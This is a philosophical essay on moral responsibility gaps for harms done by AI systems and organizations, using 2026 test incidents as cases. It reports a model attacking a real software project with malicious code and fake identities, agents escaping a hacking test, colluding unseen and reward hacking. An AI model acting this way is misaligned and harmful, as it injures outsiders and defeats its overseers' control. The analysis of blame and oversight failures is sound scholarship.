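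Jiang and Naumov prove that if a fixed number of people each act once, in order, and each knows what the others have already done, then someone is responsible for any bad outcome at some level. The number of levels needed is never greater than the number of people. With three factories that each hold 20 kilograms and decide in turn, the third level is enough.

The software company could apply this idea by requiring the release manager to see the list of faults, the types of file each customer uses, and the state of the alarms before she approves a release. She would then be in B's position, with the last decision and the facts she needed to make it. The person who wrote the release procedure would be in A's position, and would be the one to question if the procedure let the company release software without anyone checking those facts.

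But the theorem assumes that everyone knows all the earlier decisions, which tends not to be true in a large organization. It also assumes that each person acts only once, whereas an engineer may make thousands of small decisions about the same system. These gaps are good reasons to keep records and pass them on, but they also mean that the theorem cannot show that someone is responsible for every harm in a real company.

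Having people decide in sequence may also not be enough to make any of them responsible. Jiang and Naumov consider a prisoner who is sentenced to death in a state where a clemency board and the governor must both agree to spare him. The board decides first and refuses, and DNA evidence later shows that he was innocent. The board could not have guaranteed his survival, because the governor might have refused, and the governor could not have overruled the board. If the governor went first, their positions would only be swapped. Under the second-order test, however, the board is still responsible, because supporting the petition would have left the whole decision to the governor.

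The order in which people make decisions also affects who is responsible. Suppose Ann, Bob and Charles are a dance team, and one woman and one man must wear the same color. If they each choose without knowing what the others will wear, none of them can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, so each can blame the other when neither does. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. An organization that wants it to be clear who was responsible should give the final decision to someone who has enough options to prevent a failure whatever the others have done.

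#### How common are the gaps?

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees studied committees whose members judge an option, such as a job candidate, against several criteria. They used a more lenient test, under which people are responsible if they did not take the most effective step available to prevent the outcome. Even so, they proved that if a committee's procedure never leaves a gap in responsibility and never makes different people responsible for different aspects of the outcome, then one member decides everything.

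Jiang and Naumov reply that this result holds only for the class of procedures that Braham and van Hees examined. They say that many other procedures avoid both gaps and overlaps in responsibility without giving one person all the power. The dance team with Ann choosing last is a simple example. But they also prove that no efficient general method exists for checking whether a procedure can leave a gap. These theorems are about which arrangements are possible. Finding out how often real organizations leave nobody responsible would require studying those organizations.

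### Giving someone the job of fixing the structure

Thompson reaches a conclusion much like second-order responsibility by studying disasters. Many disasters come from organizational faults that people noticed and could have corrected in time. He holds people responsible for what followed if they had the knowledge and authority to correct such faults but did not. This responsibility is hard to assign because many people shape an organization's structure. Some of those who designed it have left, and some who saw its flaws had no power to change it.

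Thompson recommends what he calls "prospective design responsibility". After a failure, investigators should work out which mistakes came from individuals and which from the organization's structure. The organization should then name particular people to monitor the structure and change it when necessary, so that everyone knows in advance who is responsible for preventing another failure.

The overseers have to be independent, so that nobody can pressure them, and well informed, so that they cannot plead ignorance. These requirements, which correspond to the conditions of control and knowledge, conflict because the people who know most about a company have usually worked there for years and have friends and careers to protect.

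Thompson's first case is the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. The commission deliberately avoided blaming individuals and instead blamed a "failure of imagination." Its report contained sentences such as "Information was not shared." A reader who wanted to prevent a repetition could not tell from this which office had kept information from another. Thompson does not insist on publishing names or punishing anyone, but he argues that reformers must know who made which decisions and what else those people could have done.

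When an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers, the American agency that regulated offshore drilling was supposed both to encourage drilling and to keep it safe. Some of its officials were dishonest, but Thompson thinks that encouraging drilling would probably have overshadowed safety even if they had all been honest. The government later split the agency into three parts.

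Before the financial crisis of 2007, the credit-rating agencies gave top marks to nearly worthless securities. They had a conflict of interest because the banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. The Senate approved a plan for an independent board that would choose the agency for each new security, but Congress dropped it from the final law.

Thompson calls these accounts illustrative sketches, and they support his account of the problem better than his solution. The September 11 commission proposed a new director of national intelligence with personal responsibility for coordination, but the director never received enough authority over budgets and staff. An overseer without enough authority only adds to the number of people who share responsibility. Thompson admits that it's ironic to solve a problem of many hands by adding more, but he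 argues that the new people would only oversee, so they could not use a conflicting duty as an excuse.

### Several organizations at once

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computing and described four barriers to accountability: many people write a program together; they treat bugs as inevitable, so no particular bug seems to be anyone's fault; people blame the computer; and software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for them. In 2022, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, argued that all four barriers remain in systems that learn from data. For instance, an engineer can now describe a harmful mistake as part of a model's normal error rate, which makes it sound even less like a fault.

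More people also contribute to each system now that the work is spread across several employers. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued in 2023 that researchers should think of AI systems as supply chains. One company trains a model, another rents out the computers it runs on, a third builds it into a product, and a fourth uses the product to make decisions about people. Each can see its immediate suppliers and customers but usually not much further, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call its "accountability horizon".

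A manager can order two departments in the same company to share what they know, but separate companies have to negotiate this, and their contract may forbid it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool may not know which company's model the tool uses, let alone which patients' records the model was trained on. The model's developer may not know that the hospital exists. Both can sincerely say that they could not have known. Whether they *should* have known depends partly on what they agreed to tell each other, so people can be to blame for choosing a contract that keeps both sides ignorant.

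Even two companies working closely together can lose track of a basic fact. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that some of them had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). It also said that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. Either company could have tested the connection. If each reasonably believed that the other had done so, they were in much the same position as the four employees of the software company, except that no manager was in charge of both.

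### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

Another case that summer is more informative about blame, because both organizations have published accounts of it and nobody connected anything by mistake. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests new models for dangerous abilities. In late July, it was running an exercise in which models had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network.

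AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

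AISI's staff made most of the decisions about the test. They gave the models internet access so that the models could download tools, and because a capable human attacker would have it. They also switched off the developers' misuse filters, which AISI is allowed to do as a trusted tester. Someone at AISI had judged this combination an acceptable risk when models were weaker, and AISI admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to solve without going beyond its limits. Nobody had specifically told the models to leave outsiders alone, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. The unauthorized actions began on July 25, and a general security alert revealed them on July 28. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

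Anthropic decided how to train Mythos 5. In its first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. It later also acknowledged problems in the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and the earlier ones to poor operational security and two faults in the models' behavior: "motivated reasoning", in which a model reasons toward a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic says it had described both faults in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. So Anthropic knew about these tendencies, and AISI could have read about them.

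By October, Anthropic and AISI largely agreed about who had controlled what. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, as was standard in its hacking tests at the time. AISI (2026) accepts in its summary that a test environment must prevent harm even if the models behave unexpectedly.

AISI also tested whether better instructions would have helped. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst episode in a simulation. Mythos 5 still attacked when they gave it more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When they also added an explicit note not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 trials. A clear prohibition might therefore have prevented the real attack, but it would not have been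 reliable. Restricting internet access would have been safer, and AISI could have done it without anyone else's help.

Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how far Anthropic's training was at fault, because that would require detailed information about the training process, which Anthropic has. AISI, not Anthropic, controlled the test, but AISI could not examine the model as fully as Anthropic could. The two have begun to address this by sharing records of the runs with each other and with METR, the research organization that also studied the Hugging Face attack.

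AISI is the stronger candidate for blame based on control, but its knowledge is harder to judge. It says it did not expect behavior this extensive and severe, which is easy to believe about the fake identities. But by July 25, four days had passed since OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test. Anyone at AISI who had followed the news could have foreseen that type of harm, especially since AISI's models could reach the internet without escaping. In AISI's favor, four days is little time to change an established practice, and OpenAI had not yet explained how its attack happened.

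Naming AISI still identifies only an organization, however. Its report states that the risk "was judged to be acceptable", a sentence with the same defect that Thompson found in the September 11 report. It does not identify the office that made the judgment or the person who was supposed to review it as models improved. Anyone who had that duty and neglected it is a candidate for blame. If nobody had it, the candidates are whoever organized the testing without assigning it. AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that it has since improved how it makes decisions about risk. Blame for any later incident will depend partly on whether those improvements included putting a particular person in charge of reviewing old judgments.

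## Whether a system that learns leaves no one to blame

When the rent program stopped the payments of 300 tenants, the four employees together knew enough to prevent the harm. The makers of an AI system can offer a different excuse, that sharing information would not have helped because the system had learned to do something none of them knew about. If that excuse is valid, even a company with perfect records and communication could cause serious harm for which nobody is to blame.

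### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this excuse its standard form. The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action and can freely choose between alternatives in light of those facts.
2. A machine that learns changes its own rules, partly in response to surroundings that its makers do not control.
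3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. So they are not responsible for what it does there, and since no one else had more control over it, nobody is.

With an ordinary product, it is usually clear who had control. Someone who uses a candle normally and burns down the house is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects that.

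A learning machine upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office elevator that adjusts itself to the traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but it cannot predict what the elevator will do on a given morning. It also cannot remove all the mistakes, because the elevator learns by trying things that may fail.

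In Matthias's account, programmers lose control gradually. A traditional programmer writes every instruction and can find and fix any error. Someone who trains a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, cannot tell what it has learned by inspecting those numbers. When the system also acts far away, its maker may not hear about a fault until much later. Most of today's language models do most of their learning before release, so they change less in use than the elevator does, but their makers still cannot tell by inspection what they have learned.

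Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face harms for which no one is responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, arguing that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control of them. But blame doesn't require complete control. Nobody has it over a dog, a trainee or a car on an icy road, yet owners, supervisors and drivers can still be to blame. Some laws already reject this excuse, including California's in civil cases, though a rule about liability cannot settle who deserves blame.

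### Weapons, punishment and four kinds of gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument against autonomous weapons. Suppose a commander activates a weapon that selects its own targets, and it kills the wrong people. The programmers had warned that it might make mistakes, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow argued that an army can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for wrongful deaths, so armies should not use such weapons.

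John Danaher described a "retribution gap" in 2016. People who suffer a serious wrong want to see someone punished and expect the courts to do it. If machines cause more of the harm and no one deserves punishment, the courts will keep disappointing them. Danaher feared that people would lose trust in the law or look for a scapegoat.

Some evidence suggests that people still look for a human to hold responsible. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held the developer causally responsible for a harm even when they thought the AI had played the leading role. They judged the developer about equally whether it had ignored test results for profit or had never run the tests. This supports Danaher's prediction about what people will want, but they could want it even when nobody deserves blame.

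Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that earlier writers had focused too narrowly on blame. They distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | A doctor who cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to a patient |
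| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's AI |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfill it | Managers who look only at a system's technical benefits |

Only the culpability gap is a responsibility gap in the usual sense. In the overview *Responsibility Gaps*, Michael Da Silva warns against treating all four gaps as one problem, because solving the other three can leave the culpability gap in place. For example, a hospital might explain exactly how its AI reached a wrong diagnosis and still find no one who deserved blame for it.

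The active responsibility gap can make a culpability gap look larger than it is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that reducing a product's bad effects is not her job. She resembles FitzPatrick's businessman, Mr. Potter, whose ignorance came from arrogance and incuriosity. If FitzPatrick is right that Mr. Potter is to blame despite his ignorance, the manager may also be to blame for harm she never thought about.

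### Predicting the act and predicting the kind of act

In a footnote, Matthias addressed the obvious objection that a manufacturer who cannot predict what an elevator will do this morning may still know how often such elevators perform badly. He answered that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, so it does not help to decide who is responsible.

But people can be to blame for a harm even if they could not predict exactly how it would happen. Someone who fires a gun into a crowd is to blame for the injury, even though they could not predict whom the bullet would hit. Knowing that a kind of harm is likely gives people a reason to take precautions, and many precautions work however the harm comes about. The elevator's maker could add a rule that sends a car to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the system has learned. A maker who expected long waits and left out the rule could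 not escape blame by pointing out that nobody could have predicted a particular wait.

An event that is unpredictable in a single run can be nearly certain over many runs. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test in one of every 1,000 runs on average, and the runs do not affect one another. The chance that a single run passes without a breakout is 99.9%. Over 5,000 runs, the chance of at least one breakout is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The company cannot predict which run will have a breakout, but it should plan for one.

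In another footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". The point matters more than he allows, because a manufacturer decides whether to sell, how to test and what limits to build in. Those decisions cover thousands of future events, so the manufacturer only needs to foresee the kinds of events that could happen.

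His own example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer shows this. The designers knew it would sometimes be wrong, so they made it lean toward false alarms, which are less dangerous than missed cancers. They could not predict which healthy patients would get a false alarm. If they are not to blame for those false alarms, it is because they foresaw this kind of error and chose it over a worse one.

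The same distinction weakens Sparrow's argument. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former American soldier whose sniper team in Afghanistan saw a small girl scouting for the Taliban. Scharre says the laws of war would have allowed them to shoot her, but nobody suggested it. He worries that an autonomous weapon could not tell a lawful killing from a morally acceptable one. A commander who has heard this story can refuse to send such a weapon where it may meet children, even without being able to predict which child it will kill.

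Matthias's third step is therefore true of particular acts but often false of kinds of acts. His conclusion follows only if people must foresee the particular harm to be blamed for it, as Vargas and Zimmerman hold, and that standard would excuse even the unprepared teacher.

### What OpenAI could have expected

The details of the attack on Hugging Face were unpredictable, but OpenAI had put a barrier around the test, which suggests that someone had thought about agents getting out.

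There was further evidence in training, where some agents had earned rewards for exploiting their surroundings. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a program but instead broke into the original, copied the answer and received a reward. OpenAI said it found this in its later investigation, so the episode is better evidence of what its staff could have found out than of what they knew.

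The best case for a true gap in responsibility concerns the agents' cooperation. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that staff did not notice for weeks that a group of models had begun colluding. During those weeks, OpenAI could have said with some plausibility that it had no reason to expect separate agents to organize themselves. But this would only partly have excused an attack on an outsider, because a single agent could also have escaped and misused someone's computers.

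By late May, a team at OpenAI had seen both the message board and the unauthorized internet access. Anyone who knew what the team had seen could no longer use the unpredictability of learning systems as an excuse. The leaders who restarted the test in July could still say that nobody had told them, but that excuse would apply equally to a danger such as a gas leak and doesn't depend on the system's ability to learn.

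### Denying the gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarizes the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, if a harm traces back to some human, that person is responsible. If it does not, and the machine cannot deserve blame either, people have no legitimate ground for demanding someone to blame, so there is still no gap.

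Johannes Himmelreich, whose definition Da Silva discusses, says that a responsibility gap exists when something with at least minimal agency does harm, no one is responsible, and a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. A storm has no agency, so people who lose their homes in one may want someone to blame but would be wrong to insist on it. An AI agent's attack on a stranger's servers seems different, because the agent has a little agency and a human intruder would deserve blame.

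Tigard could reply that this comparison explains why people expect to find a culprit but doesn't show that there is one. That seems right, but it means the two sides disagree less than it first appears, since both accept that nobody may deserve blame for some harms that machines cause. They disagree about whether to call this a gap and whether anyone needs to do something about it.

Tigard does think that people should respond to such harms. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, he describes holding people responsible as a way to express moral demands, understand others and improve the future. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant partly agree in *Find the Gap*. They point out that in ordinary life people often lack knowledge and control, yet others still hold them responsible. But they think Tigard has not explained what justifies these flexible practices. Building on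 work by Vargas and Victoria McGeer, they answer that holding people responsible helps to make them more responsible. This is a good reason to blame a careless developer, but a weaker reason to blame one who already took every reasonable precaution.

### Tracing blame to the decision to delegate

Another reply is that blame can rest on the decision to use the machine. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) answers Sparrow by pointing out that the commander had control, because he or she could choose whether to activate the weapon. But control is only one of the conditions of blame. A commander whose supplier had lied about the weapon's error rate would have had the same choice, but would also have a strong excuse.

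Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, develops the idea more carefully. She traces responsibility to everyone who took part in the decision to delegate a task to the machine, including those who put it to work and those who designed or approved it for that work. She argues that the harm is attributable to them, meaning that it is fair to appraise them morally for it, even if they could not foresee it. This goes beyond ordinary tracing, as in the case of the driver with epilepsy, who knew about the risk of a seizure before setting off.

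Whether they also deserve blame depends on the decision. In Porter's view, they do if they were negligent, if they weighed only how likely and severe the harm was and ignored other moral considerations, or if the machine's purpose did not justify the risk.

In one of Porter's examples, David, the manager of a care home, introduces robots that help residents stand. The developers worked with physical therapists and specialists in aging, and the robots adapt to each person's preferences. One resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running outside. The combination somehow causes the robot to pull too hard and fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists.

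The injury is attributable to both David and the developers. But the robots help the residents and spare the staff heavy work, which probably justifies a small risk. If nobody was careless, then on Porter's account there are people who should explain the injury to Tom, but perhaps none of them is to blame.

In the Hugging Face case, her account points to the evaluation team, who set the agents to work, and to whoever approved the test conditions. Finding out what a model can do before releasing it is a good purpose, but it justifies only the risks the test requires. OpenAI could have measured the same abilities while watching the agents more closely.

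### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame for what an autonomous system does, but argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for it anyway. Goetze gives the example of a child who angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at a family dinner. The parents did not do it, but they should apologize, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would be misunderstanding something about being parents. Goetze thinks developers have a similar connection with the systems they make, and that this connection also entitles them to some credit for the good those systems do.

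Goetze prefers this to legal solutions such as strict liability, under which people must pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Such a rule gives no guidance on how to judge those people morally.

On this view, OpenAI's developers would owe Hugging Face more than an outsider would, even if each of them had a perfect excuse. But comparing developers to parents does not settle which of them should make amends, since hundreds of people may work on a model and a child has only a few parents. Taking responsibility can also be too easy. Thompson's complaint about officials who "take responsibility" and lose nothing by it applies to any company that apologizes and changes nothing.

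### Whether anything valuable is lost

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, assumes that AI creates responsibility gaps but doubts that they threaten anything worth protecting. Philosophers have credited blame with deterring wrongdoing, making people more sensitive to moral reasons and letting victims protest. Gogoshin argues that the two main aims behind such functions are to get people to behave responsibly and to get them to take responsibility. Neither aim requires that anyone deserve to suffer, and blame often causes harm itself. Gogoshin therefore thinks people should resist the urge for retribution that worried Danaher, and pay more attention to who is behind an AI system and what they want from it.

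This is an argument against blame in general, so it would apply equally to a drunk driver. Anyone who rejects it has to consider incentives. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that developers who can regularly avoid blame will take less care. But developers who take too little care are to blame, so their case is not a true responsibility gap. The danger comes from accepting false claims of unpredictability as an excuse.

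Danaher now thinks that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he argues that people sometimes must choose between options that each sacrifice something important, such as which of two patients should get the only ventilator. Leaving such a choice to a machine could relieve people of a heavy burden. This argument does not help OpenAI, because its staff faced no tragic choice on June 27 and could simply have stopped the test.

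### Whether the gap is an old problem

Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that the responsibility gap reduces to one of two older problems. The full article, *Uncovering the gap* (2025), presents this as a dilemma. If an AI system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, it should be understood as a responsible collective agent, much as some philosophers understand a company. If it cannot, only the people around it can be responsible, which brings back the problem of many hands.

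The Hugging Face case fits the second half of the dilemma well because much of what went wrong was a failure to pass on information.

But many hands cannot be the whole explanation. A single programmer might train a small system at home, test it thoroughly, and see it do harm that nobody could have expected. In that case there is no crowd of contributors to choose among and no organization to blame. Even a large team could sometimes pool everything it knew and still not see the danger. Matthias was worried about this kind of ignorance, and the dilemma leaves it unresolved.

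Llorca Albareda does accept that AI adds something new. Developers have to answer for huge collections of data and for the criteria they use in training, and AI systems are more numerous and widespread than most other technologies. The agent that broke into a program and received a reward for it illustrates a problem with training criteria. Someone chose how to score the agents' work, and someone could have checked which behavior the scores encouraged. Developers can be careless in these new ways, so investigators have more decisions to examine.

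### Cases that could still be true gaps

Many proposed gaps turn out to be accidents or ordinary negligence. In another of Porter's examples, a self-driving car on a tree-lined street fails to see a child in time because of flickering sunlight. If a careful human driver would have hit the child too, this is an accident, and Himmelreich's definition excludes it. Nobody could have foreseen the lawnmower's effect on the robot that injured Tom, but excessive force is an obvious danger in a machine that lifts frail people and adjusts its own strength. A fixed limit on its force would have prevented the injury whatever triggered it, so if the developers left it out, they were probably negligent.

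A true gap is possible when developers foresee a kind of harm, take due care to prevent it, and fail. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a hypothetical developer whose agent looks for weaknesses in computer systems by attacking them. The developer installs state-of-the-art safeguards to keep the agent from attacking systems without permission. Suppose it attacks a stranger's system anyway. The developer foresaw this danger but may have taken all due care to prevent it. In that case, perhaps nobody is to blame for the attack, although a human intruder would be.

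The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed a principle that would avoid this result. By default, everyone who played a part in causing the harm would bear full moral responsibility for it, whatever they intended. This has some appeal as a rule about who should help repair the damage, but it goes too far as an account of blame, because the clerk who uploaded a file in exactly the format the manual required would be fully to blame.

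It is harder to say whether the maker took due care. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI with bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They would accept a technology that reduces risk overall and for each person, provided that it fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes someone can set standards of reasonable care for AI, as engineers have for bridges, when that is the main question. The best available safeguards may also be too weak. In that case, due care would require the maker to wait, and a maker who went ahead would be to blame.

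The other possible gap arises when a system fails in a way that no one had reason to expect. The failure has to be new to the field, since a developer should know about failures that others have reported. The collusion among OpenAI's agents may have qualified for a few weeks in the spring, although researchers had already written that AI systems might collude. An agent that escapes from a hacking test and attacks an outsider no longer qualifies, because every serious developer has known since July 2026 that this can happen.

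New kinds of failure are most likely to appear first in the most capable systems, which only a few companies have. Those companies also decide how thoroughly to look for problems and how much to tell others. If a company never looked, the fact that a failure surprised it is poor evidence that no one could have foreseen it.

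## Whether the company itself can be blamed

In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppy safety procedures at every level of the ferry company. But as the philosopher Christian List recounts in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Philip Pettit, who made the case well known among philosophers, thinks the company itself should have been held responsible.

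People often blame companies, but they may only mean to blame whoever runs them. To deserve blame itself, a company must meet the same conditions as a person. For OpenAI, the condition of causing harm is easy to meet. The dispute is over whether a company has moral agency at all, and whether it knows anything that its staff do not.

### French's internal decision structure

Peter French gave the classic argument for corporate blame in 1979. This kind of blame requires an intentional act, so French had to show that a company can have intentions that differ from those of its members. He found them in what he called the company's internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of posts and lines of authority and a set of rules for recognizing a decision as the company's, including its procedures and basic policies.

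Suppose three directors vote to release an AI model. One wants a bonus, another wants to please the chief executive, and the third hasn't read the board papers. The reason given in the proposal they approve is to win customers from a rival. If the vote followed the company's rules and the proposal fits its policy, then on French's account the company released the model to win customers, even though no director voted for that reason.

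According to course notes from Youngstown State University, the philosopher John Danley replied that only people can intend anything, and that official structures do not reflect how companies really make decisions. The second point is a good objection to relying on the organization chart. An AI company's written policy may require a safety review before every release while everyone knows that the review never delays anything. But French's argument can survive this objection if it is based on what the company regularly does instead.

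A bigger gap remains between being an intentional agent and being a moral agent. List counts anything as an intentional agent if it represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to achieve them. A cat meets these conditions, and nobody thinks a cat deserves moral blame.

### A decision that most members oppose

List and Pettit have a more exact argument that a group can hold judgments of its own. Suppose a company's rule is to release a model only if it has passed its tests and the monitoring is adequate. Three directors disagree about the facts:

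| | Tests passed? | Monitoring adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority view is inconsistent because it accepts both conditions for a release and rejects the release. If the directors vote only on whether to release the model, the company will hold it back without being able to explain why, since a majority thinks the tests were fine and a majority thinks the monitoring was fine. If they vote on the two conditions and apply the rule, the company can give its reasons, but it will release a model that two of its three directors think it should hold back.

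If there is a third condition, such as clear instructions for users, the company can release a model even though every director thinks it should not. This happens when each of the three directors rejects a different condition, because each condition then passes by two votes to one.

The directors' votes completely determine what the company decides, so this doesn't require a group mind. But nobody can work out the company's view on the release just by counting the directors' views on it. List and Pettit proved more generally that, under fairly modest assumptions, no method that settles each question using only members' opinions on that question will always produce consistent judgments.

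Suppose the monitoring was inadequate and the model does serious harm. B was right about the monitoring, and both B and C opposed the release. A and C misjudged the monitoring, perhaps on reasonable evidence. It would be odd to blame any of them very much, even though the company released the model.

However, the example is better evidence that a company can have its own judgment than that its directors are blameless. Someone chose to let a bare majority settle each safety condition. If one director's well-founded doubt had been enough to stop the release, B would have prevented the harm. B and C could also have noticed that the votes were leading to a release and asked to reconsider. Even when a company's decision matches nobody's opinion, the people who designed the procedure may share the blame.

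### Checking an AI company against the conditions

Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that corporations are fit to be held responsible because they are "conversable" agents, meaning that others can reason with them, challenge what they do, and expect them to justify themselves or change course. List, adapting conditions from his work with Pettit, holds that a responsible agent must meet three familiar conditions of blame: moral agency, knowledge and control. The knowledge condition requires only reasonable access to the relevant information.

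OpenAI looks like a moral agent by this standard. It has a board committee for safety and channels through which staff can raise concerns, and it answers critics with reasons. List treats compliance departments and ethics committees as similar evidence. But these bodies are weak evidence unless their judgments can change what the company does. When two employees warned about monitoring, executives reportedly replied that the tests had to keep to the release schedule. That suggests that the company responded badly to a moral reason, but not that it was unable to respond, just as a person who ignores good advice is still a moral agent.

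A company whose safety staff could never change anything might lack the capacity to respond to moral reasons, and its bad organization would then exempt it from blame. Some philosophers avoid this result by blaming a group whenever its conduct reflects objectionable values, even if it could not have recognized them as objectionable. List instead proposes that regulators let powerful organizations work in high-stakes settings only if their structures make them fit to be held responsible.

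Blaming the company adds most when it comes to the knowledge requirement. Different people at OpenAI held the facts that together revealed the danger, and they could have connected them by exchanging a few messages. An employee can say "nobody told me," but the company cannot use that excuse when its own staff, acting in their jobs, failed to pass on the information.

A company should be treated as having "reasonable access" to whatever a well-run company doing the same work would have pieced together. This would surely include agents reaching the internet during a hacking test. Counting everything that any employee ever noticed would be less fair, because every large company would then be to blame for every surprise.

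OpenAI also had control, since it could have stopped the test before the attack began. So if List's requirements can apply to companies, OpenAI meets them fairly easily.

### Whether only people act

Since 1983, when he published "Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do," Manuel Velasquez has denied that a company itself can be blamed. In his view, an act belongs to whoever forms the intention and carries it out with their own body, and a company has no body. David Rönnegard argues that even if companies had intentions, they would lack autonomy, because only their members can choose what to do.

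List answers that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents with goals. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they need them to explain what they observe, and he thinks the same reasoning gives provisional support for believing in group agents. This is a fair reply to the objection that corporate intentions are only a figure of speech. It doesn't show that companies can deserve blame, since a chess program is also easiest to explain as an agent that wants to win.

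In a more recent attack, *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) grant for the sake of argument that companies have beliefs and intentions. They argue that if the members who carried out a wrong are to blame for it, the company has an excuse, because it could only do what its members made it do, like someone whose brain is controlled by a wicked neuroscientist. If no member is to blame, it still doesn't follow that the company is, because a harm and a nearby agent with bad intentions are not enough for blame. They give the example of a mafia boss who plans to murder a rival at a wedding. Before he can act, the toddler in his arms picks up a gun, thinking it is a toy, and shoots the rival dead. The boss did not commit this murder, even though he wanted the man dead.

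A company decides things through its members' work in their official roles, much as a person does through the activity of neurons. The neuroscientist comparison is the weaker half because it pictures the members overpowering a will that the company has apart from them. Pettit's comparison to water boiling in a sealed flask is better. One molecule cracks the glass, but the boiling explains why some molecule was bound to. Similarly, a company's deadlines can make it nearly certain that somebody will skip a check, so replacing the employee who did would change little.

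Anyone who blames a company should have to show how its own policies or practices led to the harm. Bhargava and Velasquez point out that BP would not be to blame for the 2010 oil spill if a foreign government had planted an agent inside the company who caused it. California is trying to show such a link by claiming that a culture of speed caused the attack on Hugging Face, but it has not yet proved this.

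Bhargava and Velasquez also say that defenders of corporate blame leave no room for corporate excuses. They ask for a case in which a group does wrong, has an excuse, and acts on a judgment that its members do not fully share. The example of the three directors can be extended to provide one. Suppose an outside laboratory expertly forged the test results, and honest results would have revealed the fault that caused the harm. Suppose also that C doubted the tests only because he wanted a larger sample. The company released the model against the judgment of two directors, but no reasonable checks would have exposed the forgery. The company therefore has an excuse, as a person deceived in the same way would.

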